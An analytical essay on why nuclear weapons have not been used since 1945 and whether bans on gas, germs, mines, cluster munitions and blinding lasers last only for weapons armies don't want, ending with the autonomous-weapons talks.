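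By the Vietnam War the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and North Vietnam had none. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon, including the physicist Freeman Dyson, studied whether using nuclear weapons there would help militarily. They calculated that replacing the existing bombing campaign against North Vietnam would take about 3,000 tactical nuclear weapons a year. They also concluded that if the Soviet Union or China gave such weapons to communist forces in response, crowded American bases would make far better targets than jungle trails. In February 1968 General William Westmoreland began planning to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam in case his troops at Khe Sanh were overrun, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered him to stop. In 1972 President Richard Nixon suggested using a nuclear bomb to Henry Kissinger, who told him it would be too much.

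Tannenwald's evidence is strongest for the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was not going to fight for it. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of the "strongest possible response" if he used chemical weapons, but had privately decided against a nuclear reply. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, asked for a study of nuclear options. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, recalled in his memoirs that seriously damaging one armoured division spread across the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. He wrote that the study's result removed any doubt he had that such weapons were impractical.

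Suppose a leader will use nuclear weapons only if the expected military gain outweighs the combined harm from retaliation and from breaking the norm against their use. Between the superpowers, the expected harm from retaliation was so great that leaders would have held back even without the norm. In Vietnam and the Gulf, it was much smaller, but by the experts' own account the military gain would also have been small. Only a case with a large gain and little risk of retaliation would show how strong the norm is, and there have been almost none.

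Deterrence alone doesn't fully explain why nuclear weapons have not been used. It can't account for the years before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, or for the Soviet Union losing a war in Afghanistan in the 1980s without using its weapons. Governments without nuclear weapons have also attacked states that had them, as Egypt and Syria did to Israel in 1973 and Argentina did to Britain in 1982. They seem to have thought nuclear retaliation was very unlikely. Officials in all three of Tannenwald's cases talked about morality and world opinion, and these concerns probably had some influence on them.

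A taboo, in the strict sense, is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, but Truman, Eisenhower and Nixon all considered using nuclear weapons. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call non-use a "tradition", which leaders keep partly because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent that others might follow. "Tradition" seems the better word for the 1950s. The norm is also hard to separate from national interest. A president who refrains because he doesn't want other countries to think nuclear weapons are usable is acting in his country's interest, but he has that reason only because the tradition exists.

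### What survey experiments found

Researchers can use invented scenarios to study situations that have not occurred. For *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, the polling firm YouGov showed several hundred American adults a made-up news story about al-Qaeda building a nuclear weapon in a laboratory in Syria. In the story, the United States could destroy the laboratory with ordinary missiles or nuclear ones. The expected civilian deaths were the same for both, and the nuclear strike had a 90 per cent chance of success. Different groups read different odds of success for the ordinary strike.

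When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear one. The share rose to about 39 per cent when the ordinary strike's chance fell to 70 per cent, and to just over half when it fell to 45 per cent. Only an aversion to nuclear weapons would have given people a reason to favour ordinary missiles when the odds were equal, so most of the public had one. But many set it aside for a moderately better chance of success. Those who opposed the nuclear strike mostly worried that it would set a precedent and lead others to use such weapons against the United States or its allies. That concern is closer to Paul's tradition than to a taboo.

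*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) used a harsher story, again with several hundred Americans sampled by YouGov. In it, Iran has attacked an American warship, and an American invasion of Iran has stalled. The president can press on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, its second-largest city. In the group told that the bomb was expected to kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 56 per cent preferred it to the invasion. In a second group, told to expect two million deaths, 48 per cent did, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. A third group was offered an ordinary air raid that would also kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion. A fourth group read about a possible diplomatic settlement that would leave Iran's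 supreme leader with a religious role, and 40 per cent still preferred the bomb.

The comparison between the nuclear bomb and the ordinary raid is more informative than the headline figure. It suggests that the nuclear label reduced support for the attack by about 11 points, and that most of these people had little objection to killing many civilians by any method if it saved American troops.

Later studies have found varying levels of public support for using nuclear weapons. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that Americans were not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons when these worked better than conventional ones. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that support fell when people read a vivid description of what a nuclear strike does. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020)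 repeated the Iran experiment and found that people were less willing to bomb the city when the survey first made them think about law and ethics. In a real crisis, people would hear those arguments, but a president would also be trying to win their support.

The main objection to the surveys is that the public doesn't decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of Cold War war games in which American officials and officers acted out crises. He found that most of them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons, for reasons that included norms and fear of escalation. War games are hypothetical, as the surveys are, but their players were much closer to the people who would advise a president. Public opinion still has some importance in Tannenwald's account, because Eisenhower thought it was one of the things limiting his choices. If the public would now approve,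 a future president will have one less reason to hold back.

Together, the surveys and the historical cases make it doubtful that any taboo would hold in a war where nuclear weapons offered a large advantage at little risk. The surveys are much weaker evidence against the more modest claim that leaders have hesitated partly for moral reasons.

The remaining possible explanation is luck. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

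Eighty-one years without nuclear use is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the chance of use had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for 81 years would have been 44 per cent (0.99⁸¹). At 2 per cent a year it would have been about 19 per cent, and at 5 per cent less than 2. The record rules out a very high risk, but it is consistent with either a strong norm against use or a weak norm and moderate luck. A norm would also do little to prevent a launch after a false alarm, because an officer who believes that missiles are already in the air would see the launch as retaliation.

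### The restraints in 2026

Russia has strained the tradition of non-use more than any other country since the Cold War. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert and repeatedly hinted at using them. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and by that autumn the Russian army was losing ground. The United States warned of catastrophic consequences, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear use or threats of it. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but as in the earlier cases, it had reasons for restraint besides the norm: fear of retaliation, doubtful military value and the wish to keep China's friendship. The three largest nuclear powers are also seeking "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

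The formal limits have weakened faster. New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, as Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) recounts. No negotiations have started since, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

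On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence 41 years earlier (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*). The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date for it. China still rejects three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

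China's refusal is reasonable from its side, and so is American reluctance to accept a ceiling that leaves China out. Perkovich notes that the United States wants forces large enough to deter Russia and China at once, but nobody has found a way to stop either of them from responding to an American build-up. Equal limits are harder to agree on among three rivals than between two, because each may want as much as the other two combined.

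The halt to nuclear testing is informal and also looks less secure than it did. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has 179 ratifications but is still not in force, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), and the major powers have kept to a voluntary halt since the 1990s. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025, and that Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny.

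The accusation against China revives an old dispute over underground tests. A country can weaken the tremors that other countries record from a small explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. In 2026 American researchers blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to detect such a test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Detection has improved enormously since 1963, but not enough to prevent a government from suspecting its rival if it wants to.

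Iran is the hardest test of the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a 2015 agreement, it accepted tight limits on uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although Iran was complying, and Iran then began enriching uranium well beyond the limits. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

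The June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Just before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which by the inspectors' standard is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran has verified where the uranium is since the attacks. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and they still don't know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

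Force has therefore probably delayed an Iranian bomb while making it harder to tell whether Iran is building one. It has also changed what other governments can conclude about belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran was a member when two nuclear-armed states attacked sites there that were under inspection. North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb, and has not been attacked. India and Pakistan, which never joined, agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

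The attacks contributed to the failure of the treaty's review conference in May 2026, the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and that Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure disastrous. But the treaty doesn't need an agreed document to stay in force, and its members still expressed general support for it. Goodman blames the failure on a habit of letting a single regional dispute decide the outcome (*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026).

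Many non-nuclear states wrote the ban treaty of 2017 because they had lost patience with the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. The treaty's supporters know that the nuclear powers will not sign soon. They hope to stigmatize the weapons so that governments find them harder to keep, as campaigners did with landmines. Countries that have no nuclear weapons but rely on American ones have also stayed out, including NATO's non-nuclear members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). Several of them once considered building a bomb and decided against it partly because the United States promised to protect them with its own. They would have to give up that protection to join the treaty.

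## Whether bans last only for weapons that armies do not want

Only governments without nuclear weapons have joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. Sceptics about bans would expect this, because they think a ban lasts when the weapon is of little use and fails when an army needs it. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, call this view "the realist dictum that only useless weapons are banned" and argue that it is wrong.

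A fair test of the claim that bans last only for weapons armies do not want has to use what officers thought of a weapon before anyone knew whether its ban would hold. Otherwise, a sceptic can make the claim true by definition by saying that nobody really wanted any weapon whose ban survived. The claim is weakened if an army keeps a ban on a weapon that its officers think would help, or if a government breaks a ban on a weapon of little use.

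| Weapon | Main treaty | What it forbids | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Development, possession, spread and use | International inspectors at military sites and civil chemical plants |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development, possession and spread | None; a party can complain to the UN Security Council |
| Anti-personnel mines | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Production, possession, spread and use | Governments' yearly reports, and monitoring by campaigners |
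| Cluster munitions | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Production, possession, spread and use | The same |
| Blinding lasers | Protocol to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons (1995) | Spread and use | None |

### Gas from Ypres to Iwo Jima

The Hague conference of 1899, which banned bombing from balloons, also banned shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had developed such a shell, and Price and Tannenwald think most delegates accepted the ban because they didn't expect it to matter much. The American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan, rejected the ban, arguing that gas might turn out to be no crueller than other weapons.

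On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the French trenches. Germany could claim to have kept to the letter of the 1899 declaration, which banned only projectiles designed to spread gas. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide, but the German commanders had treated the attack as a trial and had too few reserves to exploit it. Both sides soon had masks and were firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war, roughly 1 per cent of the military dead, and injured around a million more.

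Officers disagreed about what this proved. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use anyway. The treaty never came into force, but negotiators copied its ban into the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

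Richard Price, the political scientist who wrote the fullest study of this norm, stresses that much of it arose by accident. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets. Soldiers can in fact protect themselves against gas better than against most modern weapons, but these claims frightened the public so much that governments came under pressure to ban it. Diplomats then readily accepted a ban because they thought it only repeated the rule of 1899.

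Many governments that accepted the Geneva Protocol reserved the right to retaliate with gas, and the US Senate did not approve it until 1974. In the 1920s debate, Senator David Reed complained that American troops would have to stab and shell enemies they could have blinded with gas for an hour and disarmed.

Italy had accepted the protocol, but in 1935–36 its aircraft sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopians, who had almost no masks and no way to retaliate. Many people therefore expected gas in the next European war. In 1940 Britain planned to spray gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded. Germany made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent. The Allies did not have it, but German experts told Hitler that they probably did. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of using gas against Germany, and they advised against it.

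Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe, even when Germany was collapsing. Germany murdered more than two million people with gas in its extermination camps.

Historians usually give three reasons for the restraint on the battlefield, according to Price and Tannenwald: each side had threatened to retaliate, governments and the public found gas abhorrent, and the armies were not ready to use it. Sceptics emphasise the third reason most. An advancing army would have had to cross ground it had contaminated, and gas shells took up transport that commanders wanted for explosives. Price answers that armies were unprepared partly because law and public disgust had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. He also asks why fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas but not the bombing of cities or submarine attacks on merchant ships.

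The war against Japan is harder for the sceptics to explain. Price and Tannenwald write that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. They also write that the United States faced no threat of retaliation, which is too strong, because Japan had gas and had used it in China, and until May 1945 Germany could have responded in Europe. But by early 1945 Japan had little ability to strike back, and nearly 7,000 Americans died taking Iwo Jima that February and March. President Franklin Roosevelt still kept his 1943 promise not to use gas first.

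The US Navy, by contrast, dropped the rule on submarine warfare within hours of Pearl Harbor. The United States had accepted that rule by treaty but had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. The restraint on gas was weakening by the summer of 1945, when General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, raised the idea of using gas against Japanese defenders. Japan surrendered before the United States had to decide whether to do so.

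### Gas against people without masks

From 1983 Iraq used mustard gas, and then nerve agents, against Iranian infantry, who often attacked in large numbers with poor protection. Iraqi commanders found that gas could break up an attack, and in April 1988 it helped them retake the Faw peninsula. The month before, Iraqi aircraft had killed several thousand Kurdish civilians with gas in the town of Halabja. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons were injuring Iran's soldiers, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions on Iraq for using them.

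Price still sees signs of a stronger norm. Germany argued openly in 1915 that gas was no crueller than artillery, while Iraq denied using it until the last year of its war with Iran and then said it supported the general rule. In his account, governments also came to treat the ban as a mark of "civilized" warfare, and so felt freer to ignore it against peoples they considered uncivilized. Italy made this argument about the Ethiopians. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended the use of gas by telling critics they lived on "a civilized continent".

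Sceptics offer a simpler explanation: Ethiopians, Iranians and Kurds had few masks and little ability to retaliate with gas, so using it against them was effective and carried little risk. Both explanations fit these cases. The Pacific war fits neither very well, because American propaganda often portrayed the Japanese as savages and the United States still did not use gas against them.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its members had to declare their stocks and destroy them in front of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Inspectors also visit civil chemical plants, under procedures that chemical companies helped design to protect trade secrets. A member can demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, but none did in the convention's first quarter-century.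 Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017, and the United States did so in July 2023.

By the time the superpowers gave up poison gas, their generals had mostly lost interest in it. They had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones, and old gas shells were dangerous to store. The destruction of the stocks is therefore weaker evidence than its scale suggests against the sceptics' view that bans last only for weapons armies do not want. It does mean, however, that a government would need time to rebuild an arsenal.

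Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after an attack with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, now looks too hopeful in arguing that the attack was strengthening the norm against chemical weapons, since both sides denied responsibility and Syria was giving up its stocks. Within a year Syrian forces were dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns, and in April 2017 they used sarin again.

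The inspectors removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals from Syria but could not find everything the government had hidden. In August 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's fall, they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, the latter reported in Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). No inspection scheme could have removed all the chlorine from Syria, because cities use it to treat drinking water.

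In Ukraine, gas came back along with trench warfare. Dutch and German intelligence agencies concluded in July 2025 that Russian forces were dropping a choking agent from drones to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shooting them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Evidence points to 'large-scale program' of producing and using choking agent* (2025). According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025), the agent was chloropicrin, which can kill in high concentrations in enclosed spaces. Russia denies using banned weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

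Polskie Radio reported that Ukraine had counted about 9,000 incidents by then, with at least three deaths and more than 2,500 injuries. The count had passed 12,500 by early 2026, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. Three deaths in 9,000 incidents is very few, but in attacks of this kind the gas forces soldiers into the open, where bullets and grenades cause most of the deaths.

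Inspectors have found it easier to identify the gas than to establish who used it. The OPCW confirmed in November 2024 that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, an ordinary tear gas, but did not try to determine where it came from, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024). The University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents* describes two more reports, in 2025, that confirmed tear gas. An army can get tear gas easily because the convention lets police forces use it, though it forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

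In November 2026 a Ukrainian investigation, assisted by the OPCW, found that Russia had used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Vivdych (2026) writes in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Russia's envoy called a key piece of evidence a fabrication, while 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Enforcement may get harder because the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons, according to Koblentz (2026) in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

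The sceptics predicted this better than Price did. Russia's army, facing trenches, found gas useful again and, if the Dutch and German agencies are right, used it thousands of times even though Russia belongs to the convention. But usefulness alone does not explain why nobody has reported Russian nerve-agent attacks on the front. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in 2018, so Russia is probably able to carry out such attacks. They would be much harder to deny, and Ukraine's allies might respond to them far more strongly. The ban seems to have limited which gases Russia uses without stopping it from using gas.

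### A weapon that Washington gave up and Moscow kept

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. The weapons had worked, at least in trials. In the 1960s, American aircraft sprayed germs over the Pacific and infected monkeys on boats many kilometres away.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, but other officials saw little use for it. Germs take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore had good selfish reasons to want nobody to have biological weapons.

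The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without provision for inspections. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections, and American officials were willing to do without them partly because they thought they were giving up little.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1973 it began setting up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civil maker of medicines and vaccines. The programme employed an estimated workforce of up to about 60,000 people at its peak in the 1980s, around half of them in Biopreparat. Its scientists worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. According to Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production.

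In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

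Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans were cheating too. They found it implausible that a rival would voluntarily scrap a weapon that worked. The United States had a large drug industry and continued defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, where it had once developed weapons. Outsiders could not easily tell such work from a weapons programme. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order.

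American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake on purpose. During the Cold War, American agencies used double agents to pass the Soviet Union false information about chemical weapons research. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in 2000 that the deception also covered biological weapons and suggested that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. If he is right, a scheme to waste Soviet money helped persuade Moscow to build its biological arsenal. There were other causes, since Soviet scientists and generals gained careers and budgets from the work. But Alibek wrote that he had believed in the American programme until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no sign of it.

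This case contradicts the sceptics, who would expect a ban to hold for a weapon of doubtful use. The Soviet Union was one of the convention's main sponsors, and it broke the ban on an enormous scale. A sceptic can reply that Soviet leaders found the weapons more useful than Nixon did, and point to Soviet plans to put germs on long-range missiles. But historians still know little about when Soviet commanders would have used the weapons, and the country had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads for the same targets. Fear of a rival's programme explains the Soviet effort at least as well as military need does.

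States have refrained from using biological weapons more consistently than from making them. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin by the Gulf War of 1991 but did not use them, probably because it feared the American response. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) counts biological weapons among the successes of arms control. That is a fair description of their use since 1945, but it overstates how well arms control has limited their development.

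The convention's members later spent six years negotiating an agreement on inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose American defence work and company secrets. The American government believes that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Outsiders have never inspected the main Russian military laboratories.

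### Mines on the Russian border

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them. Armies use them to slow attackers on foot and to stop enemy soldiers from clearing the larger mines meant for tanks. In 1996 a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross looked at 26 conflicts since 1940 and concluded that these mines had rarely, if ever, decided the outcome. Dozens of officers endorsed the study, and the same year 15 retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, publicly supported a ban.

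Serving officers were less convinced. The United States stayed out of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty because it wanted mines to defend South Korea. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, waited until 2012 to join and then destroyed around a million mines.

The treaty had large effects, including on countries that never joined. More than 40 countries stopped making the banned mines, and legal exports almost ended. The United States, which never joined, made no new mines for decades, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and exported none of the banned types until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024 (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The treaty relies on governments to report their own compliance, but campaigners can monitor use fairly well because mines injure people and stay in the ground.

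Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed officers' view of mines. In 2023 deep Russian minefields, containing both kinds of mine, did much to stop a Ukrainian offensive. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa treaty in December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February, according to Brussels Signal (2025). The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) attributes the decision to the country's defence needs in a worse security environment. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

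Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not allow a country at war to withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other members answered that the treaty does not allow this either. Both Russia and Ukraine are laying mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dropped the geographical limits on American use of mines.

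Eight countries that share a land border with Russia had joined the treaty. One of them, Belarus, is Russia's ally. Of the other seven, five have left, Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, and only Norway, whose border with Russia is short and far to the north, still accepts it in full. None of the more than 150 other members has left. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, and the treaty now binds 162 countries.

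The sceptics predicted this pattern. The governments that left had given up mines when they felt fairly safe, and they withdrew once they no longer did. Most of the remaining members have never had to plan for a Russian invasion, so their continued membership is weaker evidence for the ban's strength than their number suggests. The five did follow the treaty's rules for withdrawal. They gave other governments warning by announcing their decisions publicly and waiting six months, whereas the Soviet Union concealed its anthrax programme.

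### Cluster munitions and the countries that stayed out

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. One common American artillery shell holds 88. Gunners value these shells because a few can cover an area that would otherwise take many ordinary shells, but some of the small bombs don't explode when they land and can kill civilians years later. The Pentagon said in 2008 that cluster munitions had clear military utility.

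Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003, and its defence ministry wanted to keep two types. Gordon Brown, the prime minister, gave up both in May 2008 so that Britain could support the new convention banning them. This is one of the better examples of a government accepting a ban on a weapon its armed forces wanted, although Britain was not expecting a large land war at the time.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 parties, and monitors have not confirmed that any of them has used, made or transferred cluster munitions since joining, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Forty-two parties have destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained 179 million small bombs. But the parties do not include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Iran, Ukraine or either Korea, so their record is partly a result of which countries chose to join.

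States outside the convention still make, use and supply cluster munitions. In 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine because ordinary shells were running short. Mines Action Canada lists recent use by Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, and recent production in nine countries, including Poland and South Korea. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026).

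On 6 March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) records. The Lithuanian president's office argued that the ban limited the country's defences and weakened deterrence, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*. Nearby Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined.

### Lasers that nobody had fielded

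By the early 1990s several armies could have built lasers to blind enemy soldiers permanently. The Chinese firm Norinco was advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, that could injure eyes at two or three kilometres. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that was meant to find and disable enemy optical equipment but could also blind a person looking through that equipment.

Sweden and the Red Cross had campaigned for a ban on blinding lasers since the 1980s. The Pentagon resisted until September 1995, when it renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. Officers saw some value in such weapons but feared that enemies would use cheap lasers, especially against American pilots. In October governments adopted a protocol banning the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser that month, and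 China later said it had stopped making the ZM-87 laser.

The protocol has more than 100 parties and no inspections. Its wide exceptions let armies use lasers to dazzle people temporarily, attack cameras and sensors, measure distances or burn holes in drones, even if a laser accidentally blinds someone. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had slightly injured two American airmen's eyes, which China denied. There has been no confirmed large-scale use of lasers to blind soldiers, including in Ukraine.

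Sceptics can fairly say that armies gave up very little. A soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot that person instead, and a commander who wants to stop a pilot from seeing can legally dazzle him. The ban also came before any army had trained units to use blinding lasers or come to depend on them, and when few companies had money at stake. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol as a precedent for banning a weapon early, but they are asking armies to give up much more.

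### Usefulness compared with what?

The sceptics' claim is strongest if usefulness means how much a weapon adds to what an army already has. NATO's armies could give up gas because they had better ways to kill people in trenches. In 1941 the US Navy had no good substitute for sinking Japanese merchant ships without warning, and the US abandoned the rule against it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A cheap mine is more useful to Estonia than to Britain because Estonia has few aircraft and little room to retreat. The Soviet biological programme is an exception even under this definition.

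A ban can also change how useful a weapon is, as Price argues about gas. Soldiers who cannot train with a weapon get worse at using it and learn to manage without it. Finland could start planning to bring mines back only once its withdrawal took effect, according to the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. By then it had been without a stock for about ten years. A peacetime ban may therefore keep a weapon out of a war for some months after generals decide they want it, which could matter a lot in a short war.

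The strongest evidence against the sceptics is that the United States did not use gas against Japan in the Second World War. American officers had reason to think gas would save their soldiers' lives, Japan could do little in return, and the United States had not ratified the ban. Roosevelt's personal dislike of gas probably explains much of this decision. He died in April 1945, so nobody knows whether the restraint would have survived an invasion of Japan. In the caves of Iwo Jima, American troops used flamethrowers and explosives instead, but more of them died than might have with gas.

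## Autonomous weapons: adoption in war while rules are negotiated

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had trained units to use them. They have been slower with autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for thirteen years while armies developed them and began to use some. In November 2026 the states in those talks gave themselves two more years to write a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

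### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has launched it or switched it on. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto radars it detects. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor's order.

Diplomats have argued over the definition because almost any change to it would include or exclude some existing weapon. In 2025 the chair of the talks proposed to cover weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Whether to add the word "identify" became one of the most debated issues at that year's September meeting, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Loosely speaking, a landmine selects its victim because it explodes under whoever steps on it, but it doesn't identify anyone. The chair restored the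 word for 2026. The resulting draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's parameters in advance.

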